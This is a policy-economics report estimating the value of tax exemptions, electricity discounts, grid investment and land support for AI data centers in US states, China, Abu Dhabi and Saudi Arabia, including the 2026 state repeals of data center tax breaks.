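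States can easily make this kind of error because AI equipment is so expensive. At a 6% tax rate, the original Texas forecast of $130 million would cover the tax on about $2.2 billion of purchases, enough to equip 72 MW of AI computing. One new gigawatt site would need almost 14 times as much equipment. At the same rate, Virginia's $1.6 billion represents about $27 billion of purchases, or less than a gigawatt of AI equipment. States also have little control over the total. LeRoy and Tarczynska found none that capped the tax break for a single company or for the whole program.

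Long agreements also make tax breaks harder to price. In 2014 Ohio gave Amazon an exemption that could last through 2055. The state estimated the cost at $77 million, but a researcher at Policy Matters Ohio, a group that opposes the exemptions, told Bloomberg Government that it could eventually be 20 times as much. For the program as a whole, TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* reports $1.6 billion in lost revenue, against Ohio's forecast of $136 million.

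Changes in method can affect the reported revenue loss as much as new construction does. Virginia first estimated its fiscal 2022 loss at $81 million, then raised the estimate to $411 million after updating its methodology. Some published totals also leave out local tax. A Virginia audit found $928.6 million in forgone revenue for fiscal 2023, of which the state's share was $683 million.

Many states publish much less. In April 2025 LeRoy and Tarczynska counted 32 states with data center incentives, 12 of which, including Indiana, North Carolina and Utah, didn't disclose even a statewide total. Indiana's analysts said that so few companies had claimed the exemption that a total would reveal confidential tax information. Iowa reports only every five years, and its latest figures predate the Apple data center's opening.

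Pennsylvania publishes an estimate of the revenue it loses to its data center tax break. Huangpu and Caruso (2026), in *Data center tax break created to boost economy, add jobs in Pa*, report that the state could lose about $2 billion by mid-2031. Companies there used to pay the tax and claim a refund, which left a record of each claim. But since 2021 the state has waived the tax without tracking the amount, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026).

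State totals measure the tax waived on purchases that companies made. A state that repealed its exemption might collect less than that, because companies might make some of those purchases elsewhere. The totals also include support for data centers that do work other than AI, such as storing photos or processing payroll, because the same exemptions cover them.

### Which tax is normal

LeRoy and Tarczynska call the lost revenue a subsidy. They argue that a data center company is the final user of its servers and would normally pay sales tax on them. They also see no reason for states to help some of the most valuable companies in the world.

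Walczak argues that the exemption is ordinary tax treatment. In his view, a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, and taxing the machinery used to produce it makes people pay twice. If a cloud company pays $6 of tax on a $100 server and passes the cost on to a shop, the shop has to recover that $6 through its prices, and its customers then pay sales tax on the $6 as well. Economists call this tax pyramiding.

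The treatment of factories supports Walczak's argument. Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 exempt manufacturing machinery automatically, while only New York and West Virginia do the same for all data centers. Hardly anyone objects to Texas's manufacturing exemption, though it costs the state $11.5 billion a year, several times what its data center exemption costs. Reason Foundation's *Texas’ data center tax exemptions are good tax policy* (2026) also argues for treating the two industries alike.

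But the conditions attached to data center exemptions often favor large companies. Virginia generally requires $150 million of investment and 50 new jobs, and Florida raised its minimum size from 15 MW to 100 MW in 2025. Walczak sees such conditions as an extra burden that factories don't face, but a company that meets them easily gains an advantage over a smaller competitor that has to pay tax on the same servers. This makes the exemption look specific in the WTO's sense. The immediate write-off is less likely to meet that test because businesses in many industries can use it.

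The pyramiding argument also has a gap. If a state exempts the servers and doesn't tax the cloud or AI service they provide, it may collect no sales tax at either stage. Walczak replies that other businesses use much of this output to make products that states tax, so a tax on servers would fall on the wrong transactions. That is a good reason to tax the final service instead, but the industry still pays less until a state does so.

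The choice of benchmark changes the estimate completely:

- If the normal treatment is the general 6% rate, the site receives $0.43 billion a year.
- If the normal treatment is the usual exemption for factories, it receives nothing. A site in New Jersey, which taxes data center equipment but exempts factory machinery, would be paying too much.
- Mississippi charges factories a reduced rate of 1.5% but can exempt data centers entirely. Against that benchmark, the site receives $0.11 billion a year while its exemption lasts.

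The factory benchmark is better for judging whether a state treats different industries fairly, but the general rate is better for estimating how much computing power companies would buy without the exemption, because they would then have to pay that rate. An estimate of support should use the general rate and also report the zero that the factory benchmark gives.

### The 2026 reversals

In 2026 several states stopped offering new exemptions. Ohio's legislature voted in 2025 to end them for future data centers, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the change. On May 27, 2026, DeWine announced a pause while the state studies the industry's growth. Illinois stopped processing new agreements on July 1, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*. Arizona's budget froze new exemptions through 2029, according to Priest's (2026) *Data centers dominated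 2026 session*. In July Nebraska's governor ended data centers' access to a major state incentive program, and Massachusetts delayed accepting applications for its exemption, according to Leddy's *States diverge on data center tax incentives*.

These changes mostly affect future projects. Amazon's Ohio agreement can still run until 2055. Virginia's exemption lasts until 2035, and companies that invest enough can extend it to 2040 or 2050.

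Washington State went further and began taxing replacement servers at existing data centers in July. For a 1 GW site with a 6% tax, exempting only the first set of equipment gives a one-time saving of $1.8 billion. Spread over the life of the buildings, this is about $0.23 billion a year, so taxing replacements removes almost half of the full exemption's value. Governor Bob Ferguson has since proposed ending the state's last exemption, which covers equipment for new data centers. Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that this would raise more than $25 million a year but needs the legislature's approval.

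Pennsylvania came close to repealing its tax exemption for data centers. The state House voted for repeal in June with support from both parties, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026). Both chambers passed repeal language that month, but it never reached the governor. The July budget kept the exemption and added only a requirement to report energy use, according to Huangpu's *Lawmakers Up Transparency for Data Centers, Leave $2B Tax Exemption Untouched* (2026).

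Virginia's legislature also kept its exemption after a dispute that left the state without a budget when the regular session ended. The final deal included the country's first statewide tax on data center electricity, as Taylor (2026) reports in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*. An estimate for a Virginia site therefore has to subtract the new tax from the value of the exemption.

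Texas could make the biggest change. Its legislature meets in January 2027, and the chair of the Senate finance committee has said she may propose repealing the state's exemption. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that several senators supported repeal and that legislators discussed whether to keep honoring existing exemptions. If Texas ended those too, companies that had already built there would have to pay tax the next time they replaced their chips.

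### Would repeal raise costs by 7%?

The Information reported that losing these exemptions could add several billion dollars to the price of each gigawatt and "7% or more to equipment costs." TechRadar's headline repeated the percentage but omitted the word "equipment," which makes the increase sound like 7% of the whole cost.

The original claim is reasonable where state and local sales taxes total 7%. In Licking County, Ohio, where much of the state's data center construction is taking place, the combined rate is 7.25%. A 7% tax on $30 billion of equipment is $2.1 billion, and a second set of chips would bring the total to $4.2 billion.

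The effect on total cost is smaller. Multiplying $2.1 billion by the factor of 0.24 gives $0.50 billion a year, which adds about 5% to the $9.9 billion annualized cost. If the state also taxed electricity and half of the spending on buildings and power equipment, the increase would be about 6%.

A company planning a new site can avoid the tax by choosing a state that still has an exemption. At the Carnegie prices for delay, however, waiting about seven months longer for power there would cancel out the 5% saving.

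## Pricing China's power discounts and grid building

Cheap electricity is the form of support that has drawn the most attention in China. Local governments in three inland provinces have reportedly cut some data centers' power bills by up to half if they use Chinese chips. Those chips need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work, so a company that takes the offer pays less per unit of power but has to buy more.

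### How a Chinese data center buys power

A large customer pays a delivered price that covers the power itself, a grid fee and some smaller government charges. The national government approves the grid fee for each province, and the power trades in provincial markets. In Guizhou, a southwestern province with plenty of hydropower, the energy bureau's draft rules for 2026 put every business customer connected at 10 kilovolts or more into the market. 贵州省能源局's *贵州省2026年电力市场化交易实施方案* requires these customers to sign long-term contracts for at least 80% of the amount of power they used the year before.

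Some sites get power straight from wind and solar plants. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km from Beijing, a 16 km private line connects a wind farm to a data center owned by Centrin Data. The project has 300 MW of wind and solar and a 45 MW battery, and it supplies the site with 848 million kilowatt-hours a year. The city has approved 14 direct connections with 5.46 GW of wind and solar in total, according to *内蒙古乌兰察布* (2026) in 科技日报, a national science newspaper. In Zhongwei, Ningxia, a China Mobile data center began taking power from a 500 MW solar farm in May 2026. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) describes a nearby 1.5 GW wind farm that will supply the city's data centers at night.

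Qingyang, in Gansu province, uses a looser arrangement. A state-owned company is building 2 GW of wind and solar for the city's data center park, but the power reaches the park through the public grid. The first gigawatt comes with batteries that can deliver 50 MW for two hours, according to *“专属绿色电厂”是怎样建成的？* (2026) in the provincial newspaper 甘肃日报. The full 2 GW should produce about 4 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of roughly 230 MW per gigawatt, so the batteries store less than half an hour of the first gigawatt's average output. On a still night the park has to rely on other power plants. If the price it pays doesn't cover the cost of keeping those plants ready, other customers pay the difference.

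These projects belong to East Data, West Compute, a national program launched in 2022. It names eight computing hubs and ten data center clusters, and steers new sites from the crowded east to western regions with more land and renewable power. New data centers in the hubs must get at least 80% of their electricity from green sources. The eight hubs now hold more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity, according to 钛媒体's *中国AI热潮，正把数据中心“搬”向草原*, though some of the hubs are in the east.

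Western China is better suited to training than to services that need quick answers. 安 (2026) reports in *从算力承载基地向数字产业高地升级* that the AI developers MiniMax, Kimi, Zhipu and DeepSeek all have training work in Qingyang. But training data is bulky. In *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han), an executive explains that sending it across the country by network could take months, so companies sometimes ship hard drives instead. A company can also spend more on bandwidth than it saves on power.

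### Prices at the main hubs

Local officials and journalists published these delivered prices in 2026. The conversion uses 6.73 yuan to the dollar.

| Hub | Yuan per kilowatt-hour | US cents |
|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 0.32–0.36 | 4.8–5.3 |
| Zhongwei, Ningxia (with the new wind farm) | 0.36 | 5.3 |
| Qingyang, Gansu | under 0.40 | under 5.9 |

The Ulanqab price comes from the city's data bureau, the Zhongwei price from Zhao and colleagues, and the Qingyang price from 甘肃日报's *从“新赛道”跃向“主赛道”* (2026). The American price in Epoch AI's site model is 8.34 cents.

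Price comparisons with eastern China vary widely. Qingyang's price is 30 to 40% below the industrial price on the coast, which puts the coastal price at roughly 0.57 to 0.67 yuan (8 to 10 cents) per kilowatt-hour. Fortune (2026) gives 25 cents for Beijing and Shanghai, more than double that. An Alibaba executive says in 每日经济新闻's *乌兰察布为何成AI算力新枢纽？* (2026) that running the same facility in Ulanqab saves 5 billion yuan a year. Caixin Global (2026) applies that figure to a 1 GW site using 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so power elsewhere would have to cost about 0.57 yuan more per kilowatt-hour than in Ulanqab. At the coastal prices implied by Qingyang's discount, the saving would be 2 to 3.3 billion yuan a year.

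Discounts quoted as a percentage of operating costs can also mislead. Ulanqab's data bureau puts operating costs there 30 to 50% below those in the big eastern cities. That is plausible, because Xinhua reports that electricity makes up 60 to 70% of a data center's operating costs, so power at half the price would cut them by about a third. But operating costs are only about a tenth of the annualized cost of Epoch AI's site, so cutting them by a third would save around 3% of the total.

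Much of western China's low power price comes from surplus electricity that can't reach the coast, rather than from a subsidy. When China reorganized its power industry in 2002, western Inner Mongolia's grid stayed separate from the national grid companies, and the region was left with more power than it could send elsewhere. 虎嗅网's *二十年前的大危机，让这个北方小城拿到了AI时代的大结果* (2026), a commentary reposted by a business site, attributes the region's power price, about half of Beijing's, to this surplus. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, adds that the main data center clusters are in the regions where wind and solar plants most often have to cut output for lack of buyers.

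Qinghai is different because it can export its power. One prefecture there generated 47.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, used 1.7 billion and sent the rest elsewhere. 张 (2026), in *AI缺电有了新解法！这家产业园刚获批竟吸引百亿元投资*, reports that the 17 data center projects planned there would use about 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The right benchmark for that power is the price distant buyers pay, minus the cost of delivery. A data center that pays less than this gets a subsidy, even if its price covers the cost of generation.

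### The November 2025 discounts

The Financial Times reported on November 4, 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting large data centers' power bills by up to half if the centers used Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* puts the discounted price at about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour and reports that the provinces also offered enough cash to cover about a year of running costs.

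The discounts followed complaints from technology companies whose power bills had risen because of China's own restrictions on foreign chips. In September 2025 Beijing banned purchases of certain Nvidia chips. It also barred foreign AI chips from new data center projects that had received any state money, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). American export controls had already cut Chinese companies off from Nvidia's best products.

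The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it when repeating it in *China offers tech giants cheap power to boost domestic AI chips*. The price is now well supported because officials have since published prices at or below 0.4 yuan, but the link to Chinese chips is not. 甘肃日报 attributes Qingyang's price to the city's wind and solar project and doesn't mention a condition on chips.

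The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 0.4 yuan is half price, the full price was 0.8 yuan. Tom's Hardware puts inland prices about 30% below coastal ones, so the coastal price would have to be 1.14 yuan, nearly twice what Gansu's figures imply. The 50% cut was probably the largest offered, and many sites paying 0.4 yuan probably got a smaller one.

Zhongwei offers a better-documented price cut, although it comes from direct supply and has no reported connection to chips. Its 0.36 yuan is about 20% below the local average, which must therefore be about 0.45. For a site using 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours a year, like Epoch AI's:

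- a cut from 0.45 to 0.36 yuan saves 640 million yuan ($95 million) a year, or 1.1% of the American site's annualized cost;
- a cut from 0.8 to 0.4 yuan saves 2.8 billion yuan ($420 million), or 5%.

Some of the Zhongwei saving may come from avoiding transmission losses, which costs nobody else anything. If the site also avoids grid fees while still relying on the grid for backup, that part of the saving shifts costs to others.

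A state-owned power company can also subsidize its customers by accepting a low return. If Qingyang's 2 GW plant cost 10 billion yuan and lasted 25 years, a private owner who wanted an 8% annual return would need to earn 937 million yuan a year, while a state company that accepted 5% would need 710 million. Spread over 4 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the difference would let the state company charge almost 0.06 yuan less per kilowatt-hour without any discount appearing on the bill.

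Since the discounts became public, national policy has put more weight on connecting computing to nearby wind and solar plants. Four government bodies issued an action plan for AI and energy in May 2026. In June, according to Ma, a new five-year energy plan promoted direct green connections, which the previous plan did not mention. The discounts may still be under review. GMT8 Press' *Director Liu Wuxing of the Price Monitoring Center* (2026), a brief news item, describes national price officials visiting Guizhou that month and asking for advice on electricity pricing for computing centers.

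### How much extra power cancels the discount

The bill for a fixed amount of computing, compared with the original bill, is:

Relative bill = power needed ÷ original power × price paid ÷ original price

Tom's Hardware reports that switching to Chinese chips raised data centers' power use by 30 to 50% compared with Nvidia's H20. A site that uses 30% more power at half the price pays 35% less for electricity than it would with the H20 at full price. The table shows other combinations.

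| Power needed for the same work | Bill at full price | Bill at 20% off | Bill at 50% off | Discount needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.65 | 23% |
| 1.5 times | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 2 times | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2.5 times | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 60% |

With the full 50% discount, a company that would otherwise have used H20s comes out ahead on electricity. With a 20% discount it doesn't.

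The H20 is a weak comparison, though, because Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, and it belongs to an older generation than the GB200 racks in Epoch AI's model. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) explains that Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, which makes its system less efficient than Nvidia's. If Huawei's system uses 2.5 times as much electricity as current Nvidia systems for the same computing, a half-price site still pays a quarter more for electricity than a full-price site with Nvidia equipment.

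China's lower power prices don't necessarily make up for this either. A Chinese site paying 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour spends less on power than an American site paying 8.34 cents only if its Chinese chips use less than 1.4 times as much electricity for the same computing. If they use 2.5 times as much, the Chinese site pays the equivalent of nearly 15 cents for the computing the American site gets from one kilowatt-hour.

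Power-hungry chips also need more buildings, cooling and substations. Buildings and power equipment for Epoch AI's site cost about $1.8 billion a year. If that cost rises in line with power, chips that need 1.5 times the electricity would add $0.9 billion a year. At half the American construction cost, they would still add $455 million. A 50% discount from 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save a company using these chips only about $210 million a year on electricity, compared with running H20s at full price.

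The discount therefore looks more like partial compensation for the chip policy than an advantage over American companies. As further compensation, Guizhou offers vouchers that help pay for computing services and for adapting software to Chinese chips. 天眼新闻's *聚焦2026数博会｜投资贵州算力正当时* (2026) reports that more than 138 million yuan (about $20 million) has been paid so far, shared among over 270 organizations. That would cover only a small fraction of the extra electricity for a single gigawatt site.

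### Building the grid first

China's state-owned grid companies can build for data centers before the customers arrive. In Gui'an, Guizhou's main data center district, China Southern Power Grid spent 1.92 billion yuan to supply data centers from 2021 to 2025. In March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, it opened a substation that added 2 GW of capacity. *南方电网深化算电协同实践 护航贵州算力枢纽集群高质量发展* (2026), published on the state news agency's website, 新华网, reports that the transformers on the area's 220-kilovolt network can now carry 2.6 times its peak load.

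The spending is modest for the amount of power supplied. The 1.92 billion yuan investment costs 173 million yuan a year at a capital recovery factor of 0.09. Data centers in Gui'an used 1.93 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 52% from a year earlier, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI and Data Centers Surge in Guian as First-Half Electricity Demand Jumps* (2026). At that rate of use, the investment costs 0.045 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or about two-thirds of a US cent, compared with the 1.9 cents PJM's customers pay for transmission. If the data centers paid nothing toward the investment, the support would be worth about half a percent of the annualized cost of Epoch AI's site.

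Other customers would hardly notice the loss. Guizhou's grid company invested 11.07 billion yuan in 2025 and sold more than 200 billion kilowatt-hours, according to 新华网's *日新月异看贵州｜走进数博会，看贵州电网“黑科技”* (2026). Spread across those sales, the whole 173 million yuan is less than a thousandth of a yuan per kilowatt-hour.

The bigger risk is that data centers never need the new grid capacity. Gui'an's data centers drew an average of about 440 MW in the first half of 2026, and the new substation added more than four times that amount. At 52% annual growth, they would use all of it in about four years. The grid company can't wait for demand before building because a large computing center takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a substation takes three to five years, according to Zhao and colleagues. Minimum charges in Ohio and Virginia put part of the risk of unused capacity on the data center, but in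 China much of it falls on the grid company and eventually on the customers whose fees support it.

China has far more spare power nationally than any data center district needs. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity by 2030, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs expects about 400 GW to be spare by then. Computing used 196 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and could use 700 billion in 2030 if AI grows explosively, an average increase of 58 GW. However, two-thirds of the planned new capacity is renewable, and some cities already have tight grids. Zhao and colleagues report that computing accounts for 26% of the local load in Datong.

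### Land and speed

Land is quick to get in the western hubs. One company in Qingyang settled on a plot in 18 days and received its land certificate within a week, according to 甘肃日报. The city could move this fast because it had already prepared a 17,000-mu park (about 2,800 acres). As with American federal land, the value is mostly the time saved.

Building a data center takes 6 to 12 months in China and 12 to 24 in the United States, according to Caixin Global. Using the earlier conversions, opening six months sooner is worth between 1% and about 5.5% of annualized cost, which equals or exceeds the electricity discount. Governments aren't responsible for all of the time saved. Alibaba says it can deliver a large site in 100 days because it makes the modules in factories. Guizhou's grid company cut the total time to connect a business by more than 20% by linking its systems to the province's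 investment approvals. If connection used to take ten months, a 20% cut saves two months, worth 0.3 to 1.8% of annualized cost.

Companies still waiting for chips gain only the lower end of these ranges.

### Idle chips and efficiency limits

Several cities built data centers before they had enough work for them. Zhao and colleagues report that some centers reach 80% use right away while others stay at 10 to 20% for years. A grid company expert told Caixin Global (2026) that AI chip utilization is below 30%. Local governments report much higher figures, including over 90% in Qingyang (安 and 冯, 2026, *庆阳智算规模再攀新高*) and over 96% in Guizhou.

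Both sets of figures could be right, because a company that rents out chips may count a chip as used whenever a customer has rented it, while an engineer counts only the time it spends calculating. The local figures also come from places trying to attract investors, so they are weak evidence that the chips are busy.

Leaving chips idle can raise the cost of computing by more than cheap power lowers it. Capital makes up nearly 90% of the annualized cost of Epoch AI's site. If utilization falls from 70% to 60%, the capital cost per unit of computing rises by a sixth, which adds about 15% to the total cost per unit. Free electricity would reduce that total by only 7%.

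Efficiency rules impose a smaller cost. Guizhou requires its computing sites to keep their PUE below 1.2 (任, 2026, *何以中国·青绿人间丨喀斯特群山筑算力高地 绿电托举数字新局*). Cool weather makes that limit easier to meet. The rule covers only overhead such as cooling, so a site could double the power its chips use for each calculation and still comply.

Provinces may also struggle to keep paying for discounts. Guizhou, one of the three named in the 2025 report, is deep in debt, according to TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces*. A company planning to run a site for 14 years may therefore lose its local discount before the site closes.

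### Cheap power when chips are scarce

Abundant power could help China train larger models even with inferior chips. Suppose a Chinese chip needs 2.5 times as much power as an American one for the same work. A company using Chinese chips could then do only 40% as much computing on a 1 GW grid connection. That would be a serious handicap in Northern Virginia, where a second connection might take seven years, but in Inner Mongolia the company can ask for 2.5 GW. Trivium China argues that plentiful power spares Huawei some engineering problems that Nvidia has to solve, and that Chinese construction will accelerate once chip supply improves. Companies can also keep old chips running, because they don't need to free up power for new ones.

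This argument depends on having power available, and a lower price does little to strengthen it. DeepSeek, for example, plans a gigawatt-scale site in Ulanqab with at least 160,000 Chinese chips, according to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, they would need 240 MW. Even at twice that rate, they would need less than half a gigawatt. Unless DeepSeek gets many more chips than the minimum, the site will have power to spare.

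At the lower power figure, cutting the electricity price from 0.8 to 0.4 yuan would save DeepSeek about $90 million a year. If a chip and its share of a server cost $20,000, that would buy roughly 4,400 more chips, an increase of less than 3%. But when manufacturers have already sold everything they can make, the savings let one company outbid another without increasing the country's total supply of chips.

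National figures also suggest that chips limit China's AI computing more than power does. China's AI computing capacity is 2.45 million petaflops, according to *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026). One petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, close to the peak rate of an H100. Matching that capacity with H100s would take about 3.7 GW, and chips that use 2.5 times as much power for the same computing would need around 9 GW. China generates an average of 1,210 GW, so even 9 GW is less than 1% of its output.

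Spending also suggests, though less clearly, that electricity is not the main obstacle. Goldman Sachs estimates that the largest American cloud companies outspend China's top four by about eight to one on AI infrastructure. If electricity were the main obstacle, China should be building faster, because its supply is cheaper and more plentiful. Ma suggests that Chinese technology companies also spend less because they rent some capacity from state-backed data centers and so don't have to build as much themselves.

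The case for China's power advantage will get stronger if chip supply keeps growing. Qingyang's computing capacity rose from 114,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 to more than 330,000 by early December 2026. If China had ten times its current capacity, at the same low efficiency, it would need about 90 GW, or 7.6% of the country's average generation. Most of that demand would fall on a few grids in western China. Substations finished in advance would then be worth much more to Chinese developers than discounted power.

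## Pricing the Gulf states' power, land and speed

In Abu Dhabi, the government controls the gas, the company that buys all the electricity, the high-voltage grid and much of the land. It can support a data center by having one state company undercharge another, and this support may not appear in the budget or in the electricity company's accounts.

Suppose the state oil company sells gas to power plants for $2 a unit when it could export it for $8. The state's electricity buyer then charges a data center what the power cost. The buyer loses nothing and no other customer pays more, but the state has given up $6 on every unit of gas. To find the subsidy, an analyst has to check the price of the fuel as well as the price of the electricity.

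### One kilowatt-hour in Abu Dhabi

In Abu Dhabi, the energy company TAQA usually owns 60% of a gas plant, and the renewable energy company Masdar usually owns 60% of a solar plant. The state controls both companies, and foreign investors own the rest of each plant. Every plant sells to EWEC, the emirate's only buyer and supplier of electricity. EWEC resells the power to TAQA at a bulk tariff, and TAQA charges separately for its high-voltage lines, according to *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the legal publisher Chambers. The government decides what customers pay.

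TAQA is building a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra to supply data centers. It will cost 3.6 billion dirhams ($980 million), according to Khaleej Times' *Taqa, EWEC announce financial closing for 1GW Al Dhafra Power Plant* (2025). EWEC has agreed to buy the output for 24 years. At an 8% return over those 24 years, construction adds about 1.3 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour if the plant supplies 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the amount Epoch AI's site uses.

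Solar power costs more to build but needs no fuel. EWEC and Masdar are combining 5.2 GW of panels with 19 GWh of batteries to deliver a steady 1 GW day and night. MEED's *UAE data centre policy highlights AI-energy nexus* puts the cost at $6 billion. Spread over 25 years, this comes to 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour if the owners want an 8% return and 4.9 cents if they accept 5%, excluding maintenance and power lines.

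These are the main published prices, converted at the fixed rates of 3.67 dirhams and 3.75 riyals to the dollar. A dirham is 100 fils and a riyal is 100 halalas.

| Customer | Local price per kilowatt-hour | US cents |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, on the high-voltage grid | 23.1 fils | 6.3 |
| Abu Dhabi, commercial | 20.0 fils | 5.4 |
| Abu Dhabi, industrial (year-round average) | 28.6 fils | 7.8 |
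| Abu Dhabi, government offices | 29.4 fils | 8.0 |
| Dubai, large users, with fuel surcharge | 44 fils | 12.0 |
| Saudi Arabia, heaviest power users, on the high-voltage grid | 12 halalas | 3.2 |
| Saudi Arabia, industrial | 20 halalas | 5.3 |
| Saudi Arabia, commercial, above 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month | 32 halalas | 8.5 |

The Abu Dhabi prices come from TAQA Distribution's *Utility Tariff 2025* (2025), the Dubai price from DEWA's *Slab Tariff* (2026), and the Saudi prices from Marafiq's *Power Tariff* (2025).

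A gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi would normally connect to the high-voltage grid and pay 6.3 cents a kilowatt-hour, a price the government has fixed until the end of 2027. Shops pay less than that, so a comparison with the commercial tariff shows no support. The rate for government offices is a better guide to cost, because ADDC's *Utility Tariff 2024* (2024) describes it as reflecting the actual cost of supply. The site would pay 1.7 cents less than that rate, a gap worth $122 million a year, or 1.4% of the annualized cost of Epoch AI's site. The true gap is probably smaller, since most offices also use the local network and a gigawatt site doesn't.

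The gap may not last. MENA TECH's *Abu Dhabi plans dedicated power tariff for AI data centers* reports that the emirate is preparing a separate tariff that would reflect the cost of serving these sites, so that households and small businesses don't cover it. Officials also want the price to be globally competitive. If serving the sites costs 8 cents, they may have to choose between the two aims.

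### One kilowatt-hour in Saudi Arabia

Saudi power plants ran on 54% gas and 44% oil in 2024, according to Enerdata's *Saudi Arabia's Aramco launches two assets*. The state sets the price of both. Intratec's *Track Natural Gas Prices* (2026) gives an industrial gas price of 8.06 riyals ($2.15) per million British thermal units (MMBtu), unchanged in the year to April 2026. MarketMinute's *Saudi Aramco Implements 2026 Feedstock Price Hikes* (2026), a weaker source, reports an increase to between $2.36 and $2.58 in January. The disagreement hardly matters, because it would change the cost of a kilowatt-hour by at most 0.3 cents.

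The 3.2-cent tariff is for businesses whose electricity makes up at least 20% of their operating costs. Cloud companies can also apply, and *Request Electrical Tariff*, from the communications regulator CST, sets the same threshold for them. Whether an AI site qualifies depends on what counts as an operating cost. Electricity is about two-thirds of the running costs of Epoch AI's site, but only 7% of the total once the yearly cost of chips and buildings is included. If the regulator counted depreciation, the site would miss even the 10% threshold for the next-cheapest tariff, 4.8 cents.

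A site that qualifies for the 3.2-cent tariff pays $151 million a year less than at the ordinary industrial price and $378 million less than at the commercial price. The government also offers to fix tariffs for 15 years. Compared with a tariff that started at 3.2 cents and rose 3% a year, a tariff fixed at 3.2 cents would save the site another $54 million a year on average.

### What the fuel is worth

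The estimate changes much more when the benchmark is the value of the fuel. An efficient gas plant burns about 7,000 Btu to make a kilowatt-hour, so each dollar per MMBtu in the gas price adds 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table adds another 2.5 cents for the plant, its upkeep and the high-voltage lines. The oil estimate is based on an older plant that burns 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour and a price of $70 a barrel. The percentages are shares of Epoch AI's $8.5 billion.

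| Value of the fuel | Full cost per kilowatt-hour | Support in Abu Dhabi | Support in Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas at $2.15, the Saudi domestic price | 4.0 cents | none | $57 million (0.7%) |
| Gas at $9 | 8.8 cents | $178 million (2.1%) | $397 million (4.7%) |
| Crude oil at $70 a barrel | 14.6 cents | not applicable | $806 million (9.5%) |

Abu Dhabi's tariff covers the full cost as long as gas is worth less than about $5.40. The Saudi tariff covers it only if gas is worth about $1 or less, which is less than half the domestic price.

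Abu Dhabi exports liquefied gas, so the $9 row is a fair guide when tankers can sail and foreign buyers pay about $9 net of shipping. The row can also apply to solar power. If a data center takes solar power that would otherwise have gone to households, a gas plant has to supply them instead, and the state still loses the gas.

Saudi Arabia doesn't export its gas because, according to Argus, an energy news service, the home market has always been large enough to use all of it. The $9 in the table is an estimate of the long-run value of gas inside the country if it imports none. It comes from studies by KAPSARC, a Saudi research center, cited in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Defining and balancing energy sovereignty with national needs*. The studies date from when the domestic price was $1.25, so the figure is only a rough guide.

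The kingdom gives up oil it could export. Its power plants and other users burned 943,000 barrels of crude a day in the first half of 2025, according to PE Media Network, and every barrel that gas replaces can be exported. Supplying a 1 GW site entirely from oil would take about 33,500 barrels a day. In May 2026, Reuters' *Saudi Arabia Turns to Fuel Oil for Power as Gas Supply Tightens* reported that the war with Iran had shut oilfields that also produce gas, and analysts expected power plants to burn more imported fuel oil that summer. When an extra kilowatt-hour comes from imported oil, the state pays the world price in cash, and the oil row is then the most realistic of the three. Saudi Arabia plans to replace oil with gas and renewables, which should shrink the gap.

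Saudi Arabia could forgo $806 million in oil revenue to give a company an advantage worth less than half as much. Compared with the American price of 8.34 cents, a site paying 3.2 cents for electricity saves $364 million a year, or 4.3% of its cost. A site paying Abu Dhabi's 6.3 cents saves $145 million, or 1.7%. The savings are limited because electricity is only about 7% of the site's cost at the American price.

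### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, on a 26-square-kilometer site. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the other partners.

The full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). At the same rate of use as Epoch AI's site, it would need about 35 billion kilowatt-hours a year, nearly as much as the UAE's only nuclear power station produces. All the country's data centers together used about 3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Chambers.

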